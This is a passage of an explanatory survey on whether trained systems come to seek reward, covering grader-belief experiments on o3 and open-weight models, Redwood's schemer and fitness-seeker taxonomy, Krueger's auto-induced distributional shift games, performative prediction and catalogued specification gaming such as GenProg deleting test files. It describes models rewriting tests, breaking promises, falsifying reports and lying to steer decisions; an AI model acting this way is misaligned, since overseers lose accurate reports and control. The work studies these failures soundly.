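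These agents support Turner's claim that training on a reward need not make a system aim at that reward. They are weaker evidence about a system that knows what a grader is, because a small network that sees only the pixels of a game has little chance to form the idea of one. A second difference is that developers can correct these agents by moving the coin. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand wall, but developers cannot build a training level in which satisfying the grader fails to earn reward, because the grader produces the reward.

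### Why selection might favour modelling the grader

The main argument against Turner is that a habit suited to one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas working out what the grader scores highly and producing it can earn reward on every task. Turner anticipated this argument. He agreed that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many kinds of task, but noted that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

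The two policies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong. Suppose a coding model's tests reject correct solutions on 5 tasks in 100. A capable model that writes what the user asked for passes 95, while one that works out what the tests check can pass all 100. On the 95 tasks with accurate tests, the two behave alike, so training does not favour either. The pressure to follow the grader therefore grows with the number of mistakes the grader makes and the model's ability to guess what they are.

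Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has made the selection argument more precise with its behavioural selection model. In this model, a motivation's chance of still shaping the AI's behaviour after deployment depends on the actions it causes. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood, describes three families of motivation that do about equally well by this measure. A fitness-seeker wants that continued influence, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that influence would bring, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to it. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce equally high-scoring behaviour. Turner's rubbish-binning robot would belong to this third family.

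All three score equally well, so something other than the score must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity favours a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge. It also suggests that schemers have an extra reasoning step, which checks whether earning reward still serves their long-term goal. Scoring well in training never requires this check, so training may remove it and leave a fitness-seeker. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are guesses about what is easy for neural networks to learn, and Redwood says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. *Physics of RL* offers a toy mathematical model of when explicit reward-seeking should appear. It starts from the observation that a policy could, in the extreme case, be a memorised table of good actions with no concept of reward.

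Fitness-seekers would treat their graders differently depending on what they care about. One that cares about reward for the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward) would exploit any bug it found that let it overwrite the number used in training, even if its code failed every test. One that cares about being deployed would leave the bug alone if exploiting it might lead developers to replace the model. Redwood argues that developers would probably notice the first kind and train the tendency away, but that this might select for the second kind, which is harder to detect.

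How far a reward-seeker would go also depends on what it treats as an episode. If the episode ends when it submits one program, it has little time to do more than interfere with the tests. If it treats a whole deployment as one episode, it is closer to the long-horizon agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe. Redwood also uses "reward-seeking" in a looser sense, for a model that pursues a rough idea of scoring well on the task. Such a model might edit a test file without aiming at the reward that training computes from it.

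### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that does what the developers intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between these models by changing what models believed about the grader. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

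The obvious way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. For example, when a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a set-up as a test. Some followed the user's preference, reasoning that the real graders would reward this, so their reward-seeking looked like indifference to reward.

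Højmark and colleagues therefore used further training to give the model the belief. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as though the belief were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

A model's response to a single belief turned out to be ambiguous evidence of what it aims at. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

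The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party, and the subscripts give what each prefers in the documents that copy read. A model that ignores both parties scores 0. One that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the other party scores −1. Besides comprehensions, Højmark and colleagues used two other matters of taste, the choice of quotation marks and the style of error handling. The grader's rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that they expected models to care little about, a fictional European regulation.

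Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. The model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

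They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour against each of its three rivals grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

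Another experiment tested honesty, which matters more than style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a programming task that it could complete only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

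A model that put its developer first would have shown the opposite pattern, because in both conditions the developer's leadership wanted the behaviour that the grader did not reward. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect of the new training was to make it keep the promise when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. The same pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

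Højmark and colleagues also tested two models with public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks and which had learned to rewrite the test files. On short programming tasks where the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

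| Model and behaviour | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking a promise (early and late checkpoints) | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, list style (before and after training to cheat) | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, list style (before and after training to cheat) | 2 points | 15 points |

None of the documents mentioned rewriting tests. Learning only to rewrite tests would not explain why the model gave more weight to the grader's preferences about loops, so the result suggests that training a model to cheat can also teach it a broader tendency to please the grader.

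### How much the gap can bear

The o3 results come from a single training run, from checkpoints taken before safety training. They describe what reward for capability did to this model, not how the released o3 behaves. The lack of safety training makes the results better evidence of what training on reward alone produces. But the checkpoints were first trained on human text, which is full of exams, marks and people trying to please examiners.

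The growth was clear on the short programming tasks and the promise-breaking task, but smaller or uncertain on a set of coding tasks with moral dilemmas and on more realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may fail to recall the documents. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the method did not work.

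The artificial documents create another difficulty. One excerpt that Højmark and colleagues print describes graders treating comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise, and a model might use comprehensions because it aims to write expert code. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the documents could favour one party, but argue that these differences cannot explain changes between checkpoints, which were given the same documents. That argument is mostly convincing, though a later checkpoint could respond more strongly to the same difference. They also tested several other explanations, including better recall and longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the trend.

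The definition also does not distinguish between a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. Redwood calls the first a fitness-seeker and the second a schemer. Both produce the same gap while a grader is present, so the experiment cannot tell them apart. It does count against some of what Redwood calls kludges, namely those in which beliefs about the grader play no part.

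### Models that reason about their graders unprompted

Researchers have also found models thinking about their graders when nobody had planted a belief in them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They report that such reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games during capabilities-focused training of o3 and newer models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model's behaviour also changed over this kind of training, as it came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

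This is weaker evidence than the experiment with documents, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves regard metagaming as useful reasoning that is harmless in itself, and they saw very little successful reward hacking in the part of training they studied. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, which quotes them on both points, reviews the published transcripts and doubts that they show what they are supposed to.

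A model's written reasoning can also omit what drives its behaviour. When Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. Looking inside the network avoids this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward in training and changed its behaviour, mostly its habits of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no marked increase in misbehaviour.

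### What is left of Turner's argument

Turner no longer claims that an early policy would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, and this step of the argument has held up worst. In 2022 he was picturing a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because the text also includes claims that clever AIs chase reward, and the models may come to behave that way. The o3 results suggest that ordinary training did strengthen a tendency to act on beliefs about the grader.

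His more basic claim, that a trained system does not by definition aim at reward, still stands. The CoinRun agents never aimed at reward, and even o3's tendency to do so was weaker early in training and varied from task to task. Researchers have to find out by experiment which aim a system acquires.

The results also do little to challenge Turner's prediction about tampering. When a model chooses the grader's preferred quotation marks, or breaks a promise because the grader rewards finished work, the grader still fully controls the score. Redwood's two models did rewrite their tests, but training had rewarded them for doing so. Turner has said he would be proved wrong by a system that, after standard reinforcement learning, picks reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings, and does so by acting on the reward signal itself. A model could have the largest possible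 gap on Højmark and colleagues' measure and still never do this.

Redwood's proposed "honest tests" would come closer to testing this. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then decline to deploy it. It would be difficult to get the model to believe the offer. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied already treated a stated grader preference as a trap, and training a model against its behaviour in honest tests might only teach it not to believe such offers.

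## Experiments with learners scored on their own prediction error

A coding model that rewrites its tests improves its score by interfering with a grader. A forecaster can instead improve its score by making what it forecasts easier to predict, as the cleaning robot does when it locks the staff out. Researchers have built small learners that can do this, to test whether training on prediction error is enough to make them do it.

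### A forecast that quiets the next target

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. The motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning what its users like or by changing them until they are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues reduced this choice to a game with two numbers.

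At each step the learner forecasts two numbers and is penalised by the squared error on each. Both numbers average zero. The second has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous forecast of the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero. The learner receives no other information, so its honest forecast for each is 0.

Suppose the learner instead always forecasts a shade over 0.5 for the second number. Its expected loss per step changes from

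$$\sigma^2 + 1 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25.$$

The distortion adds 0.25 to the loss at each step and removes the first number's variance, $\sigma^2$, so over time it lowers the loss whenever $\sigma^2 > 0.25$. With a variance of 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25. In bias-variance terms, the learner accepts some squared bias to remove noise that honest forecasting cannot remove here. But the reduction comes one step after the increase, so a learner with discount factor $g$ gains only if $g\sigma^2 > 0.25$, and a fully myopic learner never gains.

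Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited the loophole. The gradient measures how the current loss would change if the forecast changed, and the current loss is lowest when the forecast is zero. The algorithm treats the next step's number as fixed, so the update never includes the benefit of making that number less noisy.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every few steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With population-based training, learners often ended up forecasting above 0.5. This happened more often when populations were large, and so more likely to contain an unusual, high-scoring learner to copy, and when selection was frequent.

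The loss function was the same in both cases, so the training procedure alone made the difference. The learners did not need to represent the link between their forecasts and the later number. Some of them made forecasts above 0.5, and this was enough to give them lower losses at the next round of selection. A company that tries several models on live users and keeps the most accurate one is also running an outer loop, though a slow one.

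Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the first number less noisy then gains no advantage over its rivals, because the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. Context swapping reduced the distorted forecasts to nearly the level seen with ordinary gradient descent.

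### Present, revealed and pursued

To describe these results, Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse when they say a system has an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

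In the two-number game, every learner had an incentive to distort whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeded 0.25. The incentive showed in the behaviour of learners trained with population-based training, but not in that of learners trained with gradient descent. The formal results on tampering cover only which incentives are present.

The distinction also affects how much good behaviour should reassure us. If a large model never steers its own inputs, it may have been trained with a method that hides the incentive, in which case more capacity won't change its behaviour. Or the method may reveal the incentive but the model hasn't yet found a way to act on it, in which case a more capable successor might. Krueger and colleagues made their tests very simple so that any learner to which the incentive was revealed could be expected to pursue it, but we can't assume the same of a system in ordinary use.

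### A myopic agent that invested in its future

Setting the discount factor to zero looks like a sure way to hide any incentive whose benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
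| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward immediately but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, while a myopic one should defect every time. The test is whether designers can rely on the agent to be myopic, so it passes by defecting, even though this earns less in the long run.

A simple policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of zero passed. With population-based training added, agents often cooperated, even when selection took place after every step and so had a horizon no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation explains this. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and agents that cooperated on the previous step have higher rewards. They illustrate this with five cooperators, one of which starts to defect. It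 earns 0.5 and selection replaces a neighbour with a copy of it, but one step later it has the worst score of the five.

Two controls were used to separate the two explanations. In the first, only the longer horizon could have an effect. The outer loop used policy gradients to maximise total reward over the last several steps, and agents cooperated only when this window was longer than one step. The second control, in which only the correlation could have an effect, was a Q-learner with no outer loop. It kept a running average of the reward that followed each action and chose the action with the higher average, except for a tenth of the time, when it chose at random.

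In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main paper, this supposedly myopic Q-learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It did so because of a flaw in how it averages the rewards for each action. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches. Each further defection then earns −0.5, which lowers the average until the agent switches back. The agent never compares the two actions under the same conditions, so it never learns that defecting is better at every step.

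The three-in-five figure overstates how robust the effect is. In a larger set that includes those five runs, 10 of 30 agents failed. All of them began with an artificial memory of having defected and lost 0.5, and with the previous move set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. But the failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. Context swapping prevented them altogether.

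The result with an outer loop is stronger because it didn't depend on a contrived start. Context swapping greatly reduced cooperation there too, but with ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. The break-even formula for tampering treats the horizon as a property of the agent, but in practice, whatever selects among agents may have a longer horizon than the one written into their code.

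### A simulated news feed

The third experiment used the recommender again, with ten types of simulated user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender received one user's type and predicted which article that user would click. Showing an article at the top of the page made users of that type more interested in its topic. It also made them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they liked the article.

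Users therefore changed whatever the training method, as Krueger and colleagues stress. The experiment tested whether selection among 20 recommenders would make users change more. Over 20 trials, selection produced more accurate recommenders sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and made interests change more overall. A single type of user typically dominated within a few hundred steps.

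Some of this extra change might accompany better learning, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection had changed their users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because a recommender left with one type of user has an easier job and will be accurate partly for that reason.

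When combined with selection, context swapping did not significantly reduce the changes in users. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a recommender suited to one audience might be moved to a quite different one. Swapping worked in the small tests because the copies stayed alike, which real audiences are unlikely to do. The main finding also depended on the researchers' choice of settings. It held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than each type's interests.

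### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Krueger and colleagues regarded steering as a failure. Other researchers have rewarded it on purpose, in the hope that an agent would learn useful skills by keeping its surroundings predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $p_{t-1}$ is a simple statistical model of the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. The reward is high when the present resembles the recent past. The agent also considers later rewards, so it may put up with an unfamiliar state now to reach a more predictable one.

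In the puzzle game Tetris, falling blocks soon fill an unskilled player's screen in ever new patterns. An agent rewarded only for predictability learned to clear rows and keep the board low, and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, agents rewarded for low surprise learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent looked for the door to a safe room, although searching was more surprising than staying put. It needed an extra reward for exploration to discover the room.

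In these games, the most predictable way to play is also a successful one, because losing suddenly changes the scene. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments for this reason. They expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the player acts, so an agent can keep what it sees predictable by doing almost nothing.

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to set hourly energy prices for simulated office workers to reduce the building's bill. With a small bonus for predictability, or low surprise, the controller reached its best performance in about half the training time and the workers' daily energy use became steadier. A larger bonus made the controller worse at reducing the bill.

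The controller had learned to rely on the simulated workers' habit of moving their consumption to just outside the expensive hours. This created large peaks that would harm the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues argue that this happened because the reward left out the harm to the grid, not because of the low-surprise bonus itself. The workers were a few lines of code, but the controller did find prices that made their behaviour more regular.

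### Dark rooms and noisy televisions

An agent rewarded for predictability may find it easier to move somewhere quiet than to remove the source of its errors. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested SMiRL agents in a small grid world where some rooms were empty and others contained flashing lights that changed colour at random. The agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. In several Atari games they hid from enemies, and they did well only in Freeway, where staying predictable largely means not being hit by cars.

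Simply by facing a wall, these agents did roughly what Ring and Orseau had predicted their prediction-seeking agent would do with a delusion box. Facing the wall is closer to taping over the lens than to locking the staff out, because it changes only the agent's view of the lights, which keep flashing.

Fickinger and colleagues also observed behaviour much like locking the staff out. In their method, two policies take turns controlling one body. One is trained to leave the other in surprising situations, and the other is trained to make its surroundings predictable again. The second policy first learned to go to a dark room. When the first learned to walk back to the flashing lights, the second learned to lock the door, making the lights harder to reach. It had no separate reward for using locks, but the researchers had put a key and a door within reach and trained an opponent that made locking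 worthwhile.

According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise the long-run average surprise of their sensory input. Critics objected that such an animal should find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starves. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal built to expect food and movement would find the room increasingly surprising and leave.

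The reply is coherent, but it gives expectations the role that goals have in other theories. In Berseth and colleagues' experiments, when an agent's statistical model was loaded with pictures of a chequered Tetris board before play began, the agent tried to build that pattern. Normally the model starts each episode without such expectations, and the agent comes to expect whatever it sees most, so an agent in an empty room soon expects an empty room. Whether a low-surprise agent hides in the dark therefore depends on whether its designers have given it expectations that the dark would violate.

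Rewarding surprise instead produces the opposite failure. Many exploration methods reward an agent for reaching states that it predicts badly, which works until the agent finds something unpredictable. The usual example, which Fickinger and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a television showing static. The agent watches it indefinitely because every frame is new.

Fickinger and colleagues show how strong this attraction is for an idealised agent that maximises the variety of its observations and can divide its time among states as it likes. The share of time it spends in state $i$ is

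$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},$$

where $h_i$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of what the agent observes there. Each extra bit of entropy doubles the time. A panel of ten lights that switch on and off at random adds ten bits, so the agent would spend about a thousand times as long in front of it as in an otherwise identical room without it. In the grid world, a leading exploration method did get distracted by the lights and visited fewer rooms than Fickinger and colleagues' agent.

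An agent rewarded for what it learns, instead of for its errors, has no incentive to watch the television, because it can't learn anything from static. But this reward requires distinguishing what the agent doesn't yet know from what nobody could know, which Fickinger and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem for large neural networks.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The agents in these games change the world by moving about in it, but a forecaster can change it through its forecasts alone if people respond to them. Machine-learning researchers have called this performative prediction since a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that names the fastest route, which then becomes congested because many drivers take it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a firm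 whose predictions are influential enough can steer a population towards whatever is most profitable for the firm.

The usual safeguard against dishonest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster its best average score when it reports its true beliefs. But most of the theory assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, citing an explicit statement of this from 1956.

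Suppose the cleaning robot posts a forecast each morning of the chance that the kitchen will be dirty by evening. Staff take less care when the forecast is high, so every ten points on the forecast add five points to the real chance. Only a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, meaning that the real chance equals the forecast after staff have reacted to it.

| Forecast posted | Chance that results | Expected squared error |
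|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%. It overstates the chance of a dirty kitchen by 20 points, but it raises that chance so much that the fall in noise more than makes up for the bias. The office ends up dirtier and the forecast is less honest. If the staff paid less attention, so that raising the forecast by ten points raised the chance by only two, the best forecast would be about 63% and the resulting chance about 61%.

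Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast (one that matches the probabilities it brings about) is not the best-scoring one. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the probabilities it brought about by an average distance of 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

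Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose which outcome it brings about. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The average squared error is the same for 10% and 90%, and lower than for 60% because the outcome is more certain. An AI scored only on squared error therefore has no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast that makes the bank safer.

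For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. These rules are impractical because they may have to penalise an error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and offers a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

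These results show only which forecast scores best, and so that the incentive exists. Ordinary retraining may still not expose the learner to it. If the robot starts by posting 100%, it sees a dirty kitchen on 80% of days. Retrained on those days, it posts 80%, which lowers the chance to 70%, and with further retraining its forecasts settle at 60%. Each round fits the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, without accounting for how the new forecast will change them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Where several such forecasts exist, accidents such as the starting point determine which one the learner reaches.

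This matches Krueger and colleagues' finding that gradient descent passed where selection failed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways steering might still arise. The model may compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, whether its designers built in that search or it learned to do so. A process other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or competition between firms, may select among models. A model trained on historical data may start to steer once it is in use and has information showing that it can influence the outcome. Finally, developers may come to build powerful models without using gradients.

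The third route is the most relevant to today's language models. Their initial training uses the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, but they predict text that people have already written, so their forecasts cannot make it easier to predict. The incentive to make outcomes more predictable arises only when developers score a model on events that its forecasts can influence. None of the experiments described here used a language model, so they do not show whether one would then influence those events to reduce its error.

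One proposed safeguard is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each available action, and then choose. Hudson explains why this creates a new reason to lie, using an example from Othman and Sandholm. A manager wants a project to succeed and must choose between a plan with a 50% chance and one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the first plan and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is

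$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 = -0.69.$$

If it claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the second. The forecaster's forecast for that plan is accurate, and its expected score rises to

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.56.$$

Nobody tries the first plan, so nobody checks the forecaster's lie about it. The forecaster lied to get an easier question, and this halved the chance of success.

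Hudson trained small neural networks in a toy version of this situation, with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let the gradient include the effect of the forecasts on the decision. The networks learned to steer the decision. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but, after an early improvement, much less accurate for actions in general, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The process reinforced itself, because the worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by preventing that action from being chosen.

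Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the manager towards an easy question then helps every forecaster equally, so none gains an advantage from it. Networks trained this way did not learn to steer. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model also removed steering from networks that already did it, faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecasts' influence. Hudson's main proofs assume that the competing forecasters all know the true probabilities.

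## Recorded cases of shortcuts and disabled measurements in earlier systems

Krueger and colleagues put loopholes in their games on purpose, but programmers had been finding unintended ones for decades, usually when a program scored far better than it should have. They mostly fixed the fault and talked about it at conferences. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 unexpected results, many of them loopholes, from the researchers who observed them. Krakovna started a public catalogue the same year, and it held around 60 cases when Krakovna and colleagues described it in 2020.

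These cases predate agents built on language models. Lehman and colleagues' cases, and many in the catalogue, come from evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of programs, copy the ones that score highest, and repeat. These algorithms do not plan, and nothing in them represents the person or program doing the scoring.

### Gaming the task while the scoring works

The best-known case is an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI reported on in 2016. They had trained it to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to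 reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards on the way to the goal. Here, those extra rewards made circling score higher than racing. The game counted every hit correctly, so the agent could get its score without interfering with the count.

Most of the catalogue is like this. The score is accurate, but it measures something slightly different from what the designers wanted.

| System | What earned the score | What the system did |
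|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures bred for speed | Average speed over ten seconds | Grew tall and rigid, then fell over |
| Simulated creatures bred for jumping | Height reached by the block that started lowest | Kicked up the foot of a long pole and somersaulted |
| Robot arm stacking Lego | Height of the red block's underside | Turned the red block upside down |
| Lens designer | Performance within a formal specification | Included a lens more than 20 metres thick |

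Other systems exploited faults in a simulated world. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, but they applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score keep rising, which raised the record for such programs from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

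Feldt's controllers got a false reading, as the household robot did by standing in the shower. Both benefited from a fault that already existed and did not have to break anything.

### The repair that deleted the right answers

Very few of the 62 entries in one version of the catalogue *Specification Gaming Examples* involve changing what records the score. The clearest example is a failure of GenProg, a 2009 tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs. GenProg reorders, deletes and copies pieces of a program's existing code, and scores each variant by the number of tests passed.

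The first report is *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote talk by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators. The tests compared the repaired program's output with a file of correct output, trusted-output.txt. The program GenProg had repaired deleted that file and output nothing, which the tests counted as a pass.

Lehman and colleagues add that perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were plainly still broken. One program had accidentally deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test then gave the other programs perfect scores too. If they all received the same score, the deletion gave that program no advantage, and selection would not have favoured it.

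GenProg edited code at random and counted the tests that passed, with no representation of being measured. Weimer's list of other mishaps makes it easier to believe that the file deletion was an accident. Some variants killed the shell that was running them. Others used so much memory that the operating system started killing programs, sometimes including GenProg itself, and some emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected them of sending spam. Random edits did many kinds of damage to their surroundings without repairing anything, and the file deletion became famous because it raised the score.

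Most of GenProg's other shortcuts passed the tests without altering them or properly repairing the program. When a web server had a security hole in the feature that receives data from users, GenProg removed the feature, which none of the five tests covered. With a sixth test added, it produced a good repair. The tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, so GenProg made it return an empty list. In the programming language PHP, two pieces of testing software used different conventions for reporting a crash. A program that always crashed would therefore pass, and GenProg produced one.

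Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, look back on the project and explain why this keeps happening. Tests specify only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to write an incorrect program that passes them. Better tests are harder to sidestep, but they would not have protected a target file that the program could delete.

### Keeping errors out of sight

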